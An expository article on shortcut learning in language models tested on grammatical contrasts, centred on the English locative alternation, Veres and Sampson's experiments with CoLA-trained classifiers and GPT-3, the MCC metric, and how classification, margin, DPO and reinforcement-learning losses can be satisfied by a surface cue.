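# Shortcut learning in language models fine-tuned on grammatical contrasts, and how to tell a learned rule from a surface cue

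## Grammatical contrasts, acceptability tests and shortcut learning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to strings of words. To find out how much grammar a model has learned from text, researchers often test it on grammatical contrasts, which are sets of sentences that differ in a small but grammatically important way. For example, "Amy poured water into the glass" is ordinary English, but "Amy poured the glass with water" sounds wrong, even though its meaning is clear. The verb "fill" has the reverse pattern. "Bobby filled the glass with water" is fine, but "Bobby filled water into the glass" sounds wrong. "Load" allows both patterns, so one can load hay into a wagon or load the wagon with hay. Linguists call this the locative alternation, and its two frames are the into-frame ("pour water into the glass") and the with-frame ("fill the glass with water").

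A model that correctly sorts a few hundred sentences of this kind may have learned the target rule, which is the generalisation the test is meant to measure (here, which verbs allow which frame). It could also score well by reacting to a surface cue, meaning a word, a type of noun, a sentence length or a word order that correlates with the rule in the training sentences.

### Acceptability and grammaticality

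Linguists cannot observe a speaker's grammar directly, so they collect acceptability judgements, which are verdicts on whether a sentence sounds possible in the language. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), Warstadt, Singh and Bowman distinguish acceptability, which depends on native speakers' intuitions, from grammaticality, which is determined by a formal grammar. The two mostly agree, because linguists build their grammars to fit the judgements. But judgements also vary with how plausible the meaning is, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues note in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025).

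The usual remedy is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not. "Amy poured water into the glass" and "\*Amy poured the glass with water" describe the same dull event with the same nouns and the same verb, so the event cannot be what speakers object to. (The asterisk is the linguists' mark for an unacceptable sentence.)

### Baker's paradox and negative evidence

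Baker's paradox is an old puzzle in language acquisition about how speakers come to reject sentences like "pour the glass with water". Veres and Sampson (2023), in *Self supervised learning and the poverty of the stimulus*, derive it from four conditions. Speakers spontaneously extend newly learned verbs to new frames. They still avoid some of the possible extensions. Nobody corrects them when they extend a verb wrongly. No evident, systematic difference separates the verbs that allow the extension from those that do not.

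A child who has heard "load hay into the wagon", "load the wagon with hay" and "pour water into the glass" might infer by analogy that "pour the glass with water" is also correct. Children would avoid such errors if they used verbs only in the frames they had heard, but they also use verbs in new frames. Veres and Sampson give the example of a child who refused something because "I spilled it of orange juice". Listening to adults does not obviously correct a grammar that has become too permissive, because that grammar also allows every correct adult sentence.

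Direct negative evidence is an explicit signal that a sentence is unacceptable, such as a parent saying "no, we don't say that." Veres and Sampson, drawing on work by Braine and Brooks, report that recordings of speech contain very little of it, and that children tend to reject such corrections even when they receive them.

Children get plenty of indirect negative evidence, which is the absence of a form they would expect to hear if it were acceptable. A child who has heard "pour" hundreds of times in the into-frame and never in the with-frame can begin to infer that the with-frame is unacceptable. Braine and Brooks call this process entrenchment. Repetition strengthens one frame until the learner takes it to be the only one, and that frame then preempts the alternative. This evidence is weaker than a correction, because a frame may be missing from what a child hears only because it is rare.

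The psychologist Steven Pinker instead denied the fourth condition, arguing that the verbs do differ in fine details of meaning. "Pour" specifies how the liquid moves but not the end state of the glass, while "fill" specifies the end state but not the motion. On his account, a verb can alternate only if it specifies both, and it must also belong to the right narrower class. Verbs for imparting force to a liquid, such as "spray", take the with-frame, but verbs for letting it fall, such as "drip", do not. An experiment by Brooks and Tomasello, as Veres and Sampson summarise it, found that children used such classes only from about four and a half years old. The dispute matters for model testing because it leaves the target rule in some doubt. The rule could be a set of semantic classes that also cover verbs the learner has never met in either frame, or something closer to a record of how each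 verb has been used. Neither account requires anyone to tell the child that a sentence is wrong.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labelled sentences

Most of the language models discussed here learn in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of unlabeled text. In fine-tuning, researchers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples labeled with the right answers. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, according to *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020). A fine-tuning set for acceptability can have fewer than ten thousand sentences.

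During pretraining the model is, in one respect, in the child's position. The text consists of things people did write, and nothing marks the odd unacceptable sentence as such. Whatever a pretrained model has picked up about "pour the glass with water" comes almost entirely from indirect negative evidence. (Almost, because a large enough scrape of the web presumably contains some linguistics textbooks, asterisks included.)

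The best-known dataset for fine-tuning on labelled acceptability judgements is CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which Warstadt and colleagues compiled from 23 linguistics publications, including textbooks and articles. It contains 10,657 English sentences, 70.5% of them acceptable, and wherever possible uses the labels given by the linguists who first published the examples. A classifier reads one sentence at a time and labels it acceptable or unacceptable. The corpus excludes sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world, and those that only break schoolbook rules such as the ban on ending with a preposition. Verbs and the sentence structures they allow are well represented. A single reference work on English verb classes supplied 1,459 sentences, including "The jeweller inscribed the ring with the name."

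Nearly three in ten of CoLA's sentences are labelled unacceptable. These labels are direct negative evidence, which children mostly lack, and which is called negative feedback when a model receives it in training. So when a fine-tuned classifier succeeds on the locative alternation, we learn little about whether ordinary text would have been enough. Veres and Sampson also argue that the negative feedback helped lead their own models to a shortcut.

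It is also hard to say where the classifier's success came from. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) concede in *BLiMP* that a CoLA score cannot separate what a model learned in pretraining from what it learned from the labelled sentences. One result from the original CoLA experiments seems to favour pretraining. Classifiers trained on only 300 labelled sentences learned much of what those trained on the full set of 8,551 did, and the CoLA team concluded that the labels were mainly teaching the models to use grammatical knowledge they already had. That reading is reasonable, but a few hundred sentences might also be enough to learn a handful of surface cues, and the learning curve would look much the same.

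### Scoring yes/no judgements

Since acceptable sentences outnumber the others in CoLA, plain accuracy flatters a lazy classifier. One that answers "acceptable" every time is right on 70.5% of the corpus. CoLA's usual score is therefore the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for answers that bear no relation to the labels:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

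TP is the number of acceptable sentences the model accepts, and TN is the number of unacceptable sentences it rejects. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it rejects.

Suppose a model accepts all of 1,000 sentences, 705 of which are acceptable. TP is 705, FP is 295, and TN and FN are both 0. The numerator is 705 × 0 − 295 × 0, which is 0. The denominator is also 0, because its last factor, TN + FN, is the number of sentences the model rejected. The formula therefore gives 0/0, which is undefined. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, assign a value by taking a limit. They replace the two zero counts with a small positive number ε. The numerator becomes 410ε, while the denominator shrinks only in proportion to the square root of ε. The quotient approaches 0 as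 ε does, so the model scores 0.

Five linguistics doctoral students who judged 200 CoLA sentences averaged an MCC of 0.697 against the published labels, so even people who know the field fall short of a perfect score of 1. The best model of 2018 reached 0.341 on the main test set. According to Veres and Sampson, the 2019 benchmark SuperGLUE dropped CoLA because a model had beaten the human score.

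MCC doesn't reward constant answers or guessing, but it can't distinguish a learned rule from a surface cue that lines up with the labels. It is calculated only from counts of right and wrong verdicts, so a model that reaches the right verdicts through the cue gets the same score as one that uses the rule.

### Comparing the probabilities of a minimal pair

The other common test requires no fine-tuning. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, such as "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "\*Rose wasn't boasting Mark". A pair counts as correct if the model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Since the model receives no labels, the test adds no negative feedback beyond what pretraining supplied.

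Probability is an awkward stand-in for acceptability, though, because it depends on much besides grammar. Hu and colleagues make this precise. They treat a string *s* as the product of a message *m* and a variable *g* that records whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

The last factor can outweigh the others. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In a well-made minimal pair, both sentences convey the same message, so P(*m*) is about equal for both, and most of the remaining difference in probability is due to grammar.

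Comparing probabilities works much less well when sentences are not paired. The two models that Hu and colleagues tested on English chose the right member of a pair about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable ones by probability, the area under the curve (AUC) never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency. AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn acceptable sentence outranks a randomly drawn unacceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Critics such as Leivada and her co-authors count this result against the models, since people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. Hu and colleagues reply that their formula predicts the overlap in probability between acceptable and unacceptable sentences when their messages are unmatched. That seems right, but an evaluator who wants a yes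 or no on single sentences still has no usable threshold, which is one reason fine-tuned classifiers remain in use.

BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. In *BLiMP*, Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference between them still reflects the grammar. They are more worried about reading too much into a high score. English requires a gap after a word like "what" ("Brett knew what many waiters find") and forbids one after "that" ("\*Brett knew that many waiters find"). The models of 2019 more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it contained a gap it should not have had. A model with a general rule linking the "wh" word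 to its gap should have managed both, so testing only the first kind of pair would have led researchers to credit the models with a rule they had not learned.

### Shortcuts, and what a test set can show

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. An in-distribution test comes from the same source as the training data, typically through a random split of one collection. An out-of-distribution test differs from the training data in a chosen respect. The intended solution passes both tests, while a shortcut passes only the in-distribution one.

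Chest X-rays provide a well-documented case of shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on images from two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia and one where 1.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled images from the first two systems, and a separate network could tell from the image which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the training sites. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at the third hospital as on its own test set. When they differed tenfold, its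 score rose on test images from the training sites but not on those from the third hospital. This experiment makes the case convincing, because the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 could have had other causes.

Labelled sentences can have the same problem. In a training set, every unacceptable with-frame sentence might involve a liquid ("\*pour the glass with water", "\*drip the floor with paint") and every acceptable one something solid ("load the wagon with hay", "stuff the bag with socks"). The rule about verbs and the cue "reject the with-frame if the noun after *with* is a liquid" then give the same label to every sentence, so all the sentences are matching items. The training set has no conflict items, which are sentences where the rule and the cue give different labels. An example is "fill the glass with water", which is acceptable under the rule but not under the cue.

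If a collection has no conflict items, where the cue and the rule give different answers, a random split produces a test set without them too. A model that follows the cue and a model that follows the rule will then get identical scores, and a larger test set from the same source won't help. If 2% of the collection were conflict items, a model that follows the cue would still score 98%, which would raise no suspicion. Linzen makes the general point that, with a random split, any correlation in the training set also holds approximately in the test set. The model also can't learn from the training data which of two equally successful rules its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder.

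CoLA has a second test set, drawn from six publications that contributed nothing to training, and the best 2018 model scored 0.281 on it, compared with 0.341 on the first. Warstadt and colleagues also split the publications into training and outside sources at random five times. The average score was lower on the outside sentences in four of the splits and higher in the fifth. A lower score on outside sentences suggests that a model has specialised to its training material, but it does not show what the model specialised to. To detect the liquid-noun shortcut, an evaluator would need test sentences like "spray the plant with water", where the verb allows the frame and the noun is a liquid.

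## A first case: the locative alternation

The claim that negative feedback leads models to a shortcut grew out of an argument about whether text alone can teach grammar. Csaba Veres and his co-authors defend the poverty of the stimulus, the view that the sentences a learner hears do not hold enough information to settle the grammar of the language, so some of that grammar must be innate. In 2019 Veres and Bjørn Helge Sandblåst proposed a benchmark on verb meaning. In their abstract, which appears in News Angler's *Csaba Veres presents paper about learnability and verb semantics at AI 2019*, they object that ordinary benchmarks don't show why a model succeeds or fails. An error on theirs would point to a particular gap in knowledge about verbs. They tested XLNet, then one of the strongest models, after fine-tuning it on CoLA. Its results on 24 alternations ranged from perfect to chance or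 worse, and the locative was near the bottom.

Two years later, Veres and Sampson (2021), in *You Can’t Learn What’s Not There*, tested two models on the locative alone and found little evidence that either could learn the pattern, a result consistent with the poverty of the stimulus argument. In their 2023 paper they tested more models, and one of them, ELECTRA-large, scored higher than their human raters on two kinds of verb, a success they attribute to the shortcut.

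### Pinker's rule for locative verbs

The target rule in the 2023 study is Pinker's. Under this rule, a verb can alternate only if it specifies both a motion and an end state and belongs to the right narrow class. The rule is based on the idea that the two frames construe an event differently. In the into-frame, someone moves a thing into or onto a place, while in the with-frame, someone changes the state of the place by moving the thing there. A farmer who loads hay into a wagon may have moved one shovelful, but a farmer who loads the wagon with hay has normally filled it. "Smear" fits both meanings. If we hear that a mechanic smeared grease onto a bearing, we know how the mechanic's hand moved and how the bearing looked afterwards.

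A motion and an end state are not enough, though. Someone who drips water on a floor leaves it covered in drops, which looks like an end state, yet "\*I dripped the floor with water" is unacceptable. The narrow classes account for this by grouping "dribble", "drizzle", "dump" and "pour" with "drip", and "splash", "splatter", "sprinkle" and "squirt" with "spray". Someone who sprays a liquid has some control over where it lands, and so over the end state, but when someone lets a liquid drip, gravity determines where it lands.

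Such classes differ between languages, and learners do not always pick them up from experience. Veres and Sampson describe an experiment by Bley-Vroman and Joo with advanced Korean students of English. The students had learned that the with-frame implies a complete effect, such as the wagon being full. They also read that meaning into with-frame sentences whose verbs do not allow the frame, a mistake native speakers did not make.

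Veres and Sampson doubt that indirect negative evidence could teach these classes, because a learner who relies on the absence of a form must know which of infinitely many absent sentences to watch for. Rare verbs are a further problem, since "\*I ladled the floor with paint" sounds odd even to people who have hardly ever heard anyone talk about ladling paint. The first objection seems weaker for language models than for children. Each time "water" follows "pour the" in the training text, the model raises its estimate for "water" and lowers its estimates for all other words, including "glass", so nobody has to pick out which sentences to watch for. Rare verbs like "ladle" are harder, because a model would have to generalize from similar verbs, and the result would depend heavily on which verbs it treats as similar.

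### The test sentences and the human ratings

The test set had 274 sentences. Half of them (137) used alternating verbs and were all acceptable. The other 137 used verbs that allow only one frame. These were either into-only verbs such as "pour" (sometimes with "onto" or "on" instead of "into") or with-only verbs such as "coat", as in "coat the cake with chocolate". Half of the sentences with one-frame verbs were unacceptable, and each of these had an acceptable version built from the same verb and nouns.

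One hundred people rated the 137 sentences with one-frame verbs on a six-point scale. They skipped the alternating verbs, on which earlier volunteers had made practically no mistakes. The MCC between their ratings and the labels was 0.592 for into-only verbs and 0.427 for with-only verbs.

Those are low scores for a contrast that textbooks treat as settled, and the way they were calculated may be part of the reason. MCC needs yes/no verdicts. Veres and Sampson describe comparing the ratings with a list of ones and zeros, but they give no cut-off for turning a rating into a yes or a no. If they correlated the ratings directly, a rater could rank every acceptable sentence above every unacceptable one and still score below 1. For example, if a rater gives two acceptable sentences a 6 and a 4, and two unacceptable ones a 3 and a 1, the correlation with the labels is only 0.83. A model that answers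 yes or no doesn't lose points this way, so "better than human" needs some care here.

### BERT's bias towards "acceptable"

Veres and Sampson first fine-tuned BERT on CoLA. As a control, they gave it the alternating sentences and copies with two neighbouring words swapped. BERT separated the originals from the copies perfectly, with an MCC of 1.0. On the real locative violations, its MCC was 0.27 for with-only verbs and 0.05 for into-only verbs.

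The accuracies behind the 0.27 are more telling than the score. BERT accepted all the acceptable with-only sentences and rejected 16% of the unacceptable ones. Imagine 100 sentences of each kind. Then TP is 100, FN is 0, TN is 16 and FP is 84, and the formula gives

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{100 \times 16 - 84 \times 0}{\sqrt{184 \times 100 \times 100 \times 16}} = \frac{1600}{5426} \approx 0.29$$

This is close to the published 0.27, and rounding or slightly unequal groups could explain the difference. BERT labeled 184 of the 200 imaginary sentences "acceptable", so the MCC of 0.27 comes from a model that rarely rejects a sentence, although the score alone could be mistaken for a weak grasp of the rule across many sentences.

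With into-only verbs, BERT accepted 90% of the acceptable sentences and rejected 14% of the unacceptable ones, which gives a score of about 0.06. The gap between 0.27 and 0.05 arises almost entirely because BERT rejected a tenth of the acceptable into-only sentences. It missed nearly the same share of violations with both types of verb, 86% with into-only verbs and 84% with the other type. The whole set held only about 68 unacceptable sentences, so that difference comes to roughly one sentence.

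After fine-tuning, BERT reached only 70% accuracy on validation sentences from CoLA, about what a model would score on the whole corpus by always answering "acceptable". RoBERTa, a later version of BERT pretrained on far more text, reached 86%. Yet RoBERTa rejected only 9% of the unacceptable with-only sentences, compared with 45% of the unacceptable into-only ones. A model can therefore score respectably on CoLA and still fail almost completely on one half of the locative contrast.

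### Liquids and the verb embeddings

To explain the errors, Veres and Sampson examined the verbs' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which BERT represents each word in its context. They took the embeddings from BERT before fine-tuning, averaged them over its last four layers and projected them into two dimensions. The into-only and with-only verbs formed two clusters, which at first seem to match Pinker's distinction between verbs of motion and verbs of end state.

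Veres and Sampson prefer a simpler explanation. A model that learns about words from their surroundings would naturally group verbs by the nouns that accompany them. "Pour", "dribble", "slop" and "slosh" describe actions done with liquids, while "bandage", "bind", "decorate" and "bombard" do not. Whether the moved substance is a liquid is therefore a surface cue that separates into-only verbs from with-only verbs fairly well.

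On the plot, the alternating verbs "squirt", "sprinkle" and "spray" lie next to "dribble", "pour" and "spew", which do not alternate. Pinker's narrow classes divide this group, since gravity moves the liquid in "dribble" and force moves it in "squirt". A model that registers only the liquid has no basis for distinguishing them, and might well extend the with-frame from "spray the plant with water" to "\*pour the glass with water".

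CoLA's labelled examples mark certain verbs as unacceptable in certain frames. If those verbs occupy their own region of the embedding space, a classifier can learn to reject the frame throughout that region. If the region also contains verbs that allow both frames, the labels conflict and learning is weaker. In both cases the classifier has learned about regions of verbs associated with liquids, and it may have learned nothing about motion or end states. On this account, pretraining could build the regions, but the classifier needs the labels to learn which frame to reject in them.

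From this, Veres and Sampson predicted that into-only verbs would be harder than with-only verbs, because into-only verbs lie closer to the alternating ones. Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018) had found the same order of difficulty when predicting frames from word embeddings, in *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*. Veres and Sampson also predicted that into-only verbs that take solids would be easier than those that take liquids, and that a model with no labelled examples would do badly on all the verbs.

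The plot is weak evidence because two dimensions discard most of what an embedding contains, and verbs that overlap in the plot may be easy to separate in the full space. Veres and Sampson also cite BERT's acceptance of unacceptable sentences like "\*Carla poured the pitcher with lemonade" as the overgeneralisation they expected. But BERT accepted unacceptable sentences at almost the same rate for with-only verbs, which hardly overlap with the alternating ones.

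### Verbs for solids

For the test with solids, Veres and Sampson wrote new sentences around verbs such as "attach", "glue" and "pin". One can glue posters on the wall, but "\*glue the wall with posters" is bad, perhaps worse than "\*pour the glass with water". They tested five models already fine-tuned on CoLA, and later two versions of GPT-3, which they prompted for judgments instead of fine-tuning. The models' MCCs were as follows.

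| Judge | Fine-tuned on CoLA | Into-only | With-only | Into-only, solids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.592 | 0.427 | 1.0 |
| DistilBERT | yes | 0.038 | 0.177 | 0.00 |
| BERT-base | yes | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| BERT-large | yes | 0.344 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ELECTRA-base | yes | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| ELECTRA-large | yes | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| text-davinci-002 | no | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | no | 0.0 | −0.24 | 0.0 |

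As predicted, the correlation between people's judgments and the labels rose, from 0.592 to 1.0. The second figure comes from a small number of volunteers, though, and graded ratings can correlate perfectly with the labels only if every acceptable sentence gets one rating and every unacceptable sentence gets another. The volunteers may have answered yes or no instead, in which case some of the improvement reflects a change of method.

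Among the fine-tuned models, the solid verbs lowered the scores of DistilBERT and both BERTs compared with the ordinary into-only verbs, left ELECTRA-large's score unchanged, and raised only ELECTRA-base's. Veres and Sampson acknowledge that the manipulation did not reliably work and suggest that unknown properties of the models may have weakened its effect. They report no plot for the solid verbs, so it is uncertain whether changing the verbs removed the overlap at all, especially since "load" also alternates and can take a solid as its object.

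The prediction is also less certain than it seems, because a model could use the liquid cue in more than one way. A model that confuses "pour" with "spray" accepts too many with-frames for liquids, and it should improve on solids. Another model might have learned from CoLA's labels to reject the with-frame whenever the substance is a liquid. It would do well on "pour" and badly on "glue", because the cue gives it no basis for rejecting "glue the wall with posters". ELECTRA-large scored 0.62 with and without liquids, which fits neither description, so the liquid cue alone does not explain the one success that the shortcut was meant to explain.

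Veres and Sampson write that a powerful model may have found subtler features, but that they have no way of determining which. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because any success without an obvious cue could be attributed to an unidentified one. The test set already included alternating verbs, which can supply conflict items such as "spray the plant with water", but they report scores on these verbs only for BERT, which accepted nearly everything.

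Even ELECTRA-large probably let many violations through. If a model accepts all the acceptable sentences and rejects a share *x* of an equal number of unacceptable ones, the MCC formula simplifies to

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{\frac{x}{2-x}}$$

A score of 0.62 then means rejecting about 56% of the violations, and 0.74 means about 71%. (ELECTRA-large's own pattern of errors could differ, since Veres and Sampson give its MCCs without the accuracies.)

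Small differences in the table deserve little weight. If the 137 sentences were split evenly, each of the first two scores rests on about 68 of them, and a correlation near 0.6 on that many sentences has a standard error of about 0.08. ELECTRA-large's lead over people on into-only verbs is 0.03. Scores also differed between two versions of BERT-base, the same network trained on the same corpus. The version Veres and Sampson fine-tuned scored 0.27 on with-only verbs and 0.05 on into-only verbs, while the version available as a ready-made download scored 0.21 and 0.13.

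### What the labels explain

BERT-large and ELECTRA-large are about the same size, with 340 and 335 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but ELECTRA-large scored 0.74 on with-only verbs and BERT-large scored 0.12. CoLA's labels cannot explain that gap, because both models received them.

The models differ in pretraining. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while ELECTRA learns to spot words that a small helper network has replaced with plausible alternatives. This could have given ELECTRA a form of negative evidence, in the form of words that don't belong, before it saw any linguist's labels. The comparison shows that a network with the same kind of labels and about the same capacity can still fail. It doesn't prove that pretraining made the difference, since the fine-tuning recipes may also have differed.

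CoLA also overlaps with the test. Veres and Sampson quote two CoLA entries to show that the corpus contains direct negative evidence on the locative: "carla poured lemonade into the pitcher", marked acceptable, and "carla poured the pitcher with lemonade", marked unacceptable. The same pair is their sample test item for into-only verbs. A fine-tuned model could get this pair right from memory, without using the rule or any cue about liquids. Veres and Sampson do not count how many other test sentences appear in CoLA. However, they also give the unacceptable sentence as an example of a violation that BERT accepted, so if BERT saw it in training, it did not retain its label.

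### Models without acceptability labels

Veres and Sampson concluded that results from models fine-tuned on CoLA, including their own earlier results, could not settle the dispute over innate grammar. They turned to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, reasoning that it receives no labelled data in training. They looked for a prompt that produced accurate yes/no judgements on 32 CoLA sentences, then used it on the locatives. text-davinci-002 scored 0.7 on the CoLA sentences but 0.11 on into-only verbs, 0.0 on with-only verbs and 0.24 on solids. Its usual error, like BERT's, was to classify everything as grammatical.

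The high CoLA scores support their reading. Both GPT-3 versions could evidently do the task, and davinci-instruct-beta reached 0.88 on CoLA while scoring zero or below on every kind of locative. However, the CoLA sample includes errors as obvious as "They can happy", and Veres and Sampson had chosen the prompt because it worked on those sentences.

The claim that the model had seen no labels is harder to accept. Veres and Sampson describe text-davinci-002 as designed to follow instructions, and its makers normally build such models by further training them on answers that people have written or rated. Those answers may have included grammar corrections, but outsiders cannot check.

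Even if text-davinci-002 had no relevant labels, it also differed from ELECTRA-large in its network, its pretraining task and its size (it was about 500 times larger), and it was tested with a question in English instead of a trained classifier. Any of these differences could have lowered the score. A model's answer to a prompt can also differ from the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. CoLA's labels didn't do much for the weaker models either. BERT-base scored 0.13, 0.21 and 0.00, about as low as text-davinci-002's 0.11, 0.0 and 0.24, although Veres and Sampson write that even the fine-tuned BERT outperformed GPT-3.

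In an informal session, Veres and Sampson asked ChatGPT about "Amy poured the glass with water". ChatGPT called the sentence grammatical but added that "Amy poured water into the glass" would sound more natural. After an intervening question about cleaning a glass with water, it still accepted the sentence, now interpreting it to mean that Amy poured a glass that had water in it. Veres and Sampson treat these answers as failures, and the grammaticality judgments are wrong. But the suggested rewording uses the frame that "pour" allows, and a yes/no score leaves out that information.

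Another study of text-davinci-002 gives more reason to suspect that the question was at fault. Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, tested it on English causatives, where "Someone rolled the ball" is fine and "\*Someone laughed the man" is not. After a practice session, they showed it two descriptions of the same event, such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark", and asked it to rate one of them on a five-point scale. Across verbs, the difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.92 with the same difference for adult speakers.

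The model that called nearly every locative grammatical tracked fine differences between causative verbs once it could compare sentences and give graded ratings. Both studies concern the same puzzle about verbs, but they test different constructions, and only the causative study helped the model with a practice session. Nobody can now follow this up by collecting the same ratings for locatives from text-davinci-002, because OpenAI has withdrawn it. The withdrawal also forced Ambridge and Blything to use a less capable model to test invented verbs.

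More narrowly, the 2023 study does show that several classifiers trained on CoLA accepted most impossible locatives, which largely explains the smaller ones' low scores. ELECTRA-large did much better, but it had been trained on a labelled corpus that contains at least one of the test pairs. Veres and Sampson also found a plausible cue that matches the rule for "pour" and "decorate" but not for "spray", though they did not show that any model relied on it. They changed the test verbs, with mixed results, but never altered the cue in a model's training data or embeddings to see whether its judgments changed.

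### Later locative tests

A larger study without acceptability labels suggests the opposite of the GPT-3 result. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 14 models that had only been pretrained. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, so one extra bit means a word is half as likely. For each of 20 locative verbs, they subtracted the average surprisal per word in the verb's usual frame from that in its less usual frame. In LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 model, the difference averaged 1.78 bits for verbs they classed as restricted and 0.28 bits for verbs they classed as free. The two groups were 1.42 standard deviations apart. The average difference was larger for restricted verbs in all 14 models, including the smallest GPT-2 (1.01 versus 0.20 bits).

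If those figures hold, pretraining alone gives models some sensitivity to which frame a locative verb takes, but there are reasons for caution. Guo and colleagues had no human ratings for their locative verbs and relied partly on how often each verb occurs in each frame. A model can assign a frame low probability because it is rare, even if speakers accept it. The verb lists also conflict with Pinker's. "Sprinkle", "splash" and "squirt" appear among the restricted verbs, although he puts them in the alternating class with "spray". "Fill" appears among the free verbs, although "\*fill water into the glass" is a standard example of a bad sentence. The paper's full results also include scores for a middle group of weakly restricted locatives, but its verb list has no such group.

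*Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) instead tests spray/load verbs with a multiple-choice puzzle in which a model sees a series of related sentences and picks the next one. This can test whether a model relates the two frames of an alternating verb, but not whether it treats "pour" as ungrammatical in one of them.

The newest models that Guo and colleagues tested, LLaMA-2 and OLMo, are well behind the systems of 2026. A firmer locative result would need people's ratings of the same sentences, verb by verb. Guo and colleagues had 50,000 judgements for dative verbs such as "give" and found no comparable collection for locatives, but Ambridge and Blything cite several smaller studies of English locatives.

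## What negative feedback rewards, and why a surface cue can satisfy it

Training on CoLA's labels adjusted ELECTRA-large's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from what its trainers want. This is true whether the model learned a rule about verbs or a cue about liquids. Trainers can build negative feedback into the loss in several ways, and a model can reduce the loss in each case without learning any grammar.

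### Four ways to mark a sentence as bad

Training on CoLA is labelled classification. The model gives each sentence *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the label *y* is +1 for an acceptable sentence and −1 for an unacceptable one. The cross-entropy loss for one sentence is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)}\right)$$

If the model gives "\*pour the glass with water" a score of 2, the loss is 2.13. A score of −2 lowers the loss to 0.13. Only the score and the label enter the formula, so the model gets no information about which part of the sentence was wrong.

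A model that predicts words can also learn from bad examples without a classifier on top. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, took ordinary sentences such as "An industrial park with several companies is located..." and paired the correct verb "is" with the incorrect "are". Their margin loss compares the two words' probabilities after the same preceding words *h*:

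$$L = \max\left(0,\ \delta - \left[\log p(\text{is} \mid h) - \log p(\text{are} \mid h)\right]\right)$$

Noji and Takamura set the margin δ to 10, so the loss reaches 0 only when the good word is about 22,000 times as probable as the bad one. Comparing single words works for agreement because the words before the verb determine which form is right. It works less well for the locative because "glass" is not yet an error after "Amy poured the", since the sentence could continue "of water down the sink". They also tried a version that compares the probabilities of whole sentences, which would be the natural choice for locatives.

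Developers of chat models often use preference pairs, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). π gives the probabilities of the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> gives those of a frozen copy from before training. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the copy, than the rejected one.

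In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own sentences and a reward *r*(*x*) scores each of them. Training raises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best solution multiplies each sentence's old probability by e<sup>*r*(*x*)/β</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on examples to predict how people would react to a sentence.

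### Any separating feature lowers the loss

A feature *f* that equals +1 on every acceptable sentence in the training set and −1 on every unacceptable one could be the rule about locative verbs or a surface cue, such as the absence of a liquid after "with". A classifier with the score 5*f*(*x*) has a cross-entropy loss of 0.007 per sentence, and a larger multiplier lowers it further. Favouring sentences with *f* = +1 strongly enough brings a language model's margin loss to 0 and its DPO loss arbitrarily close to 0. A reward model that computes *f* predicts the feedback in its training set perfectly, and reinforcement learning then makes sentences with *f* = +1 more probable.

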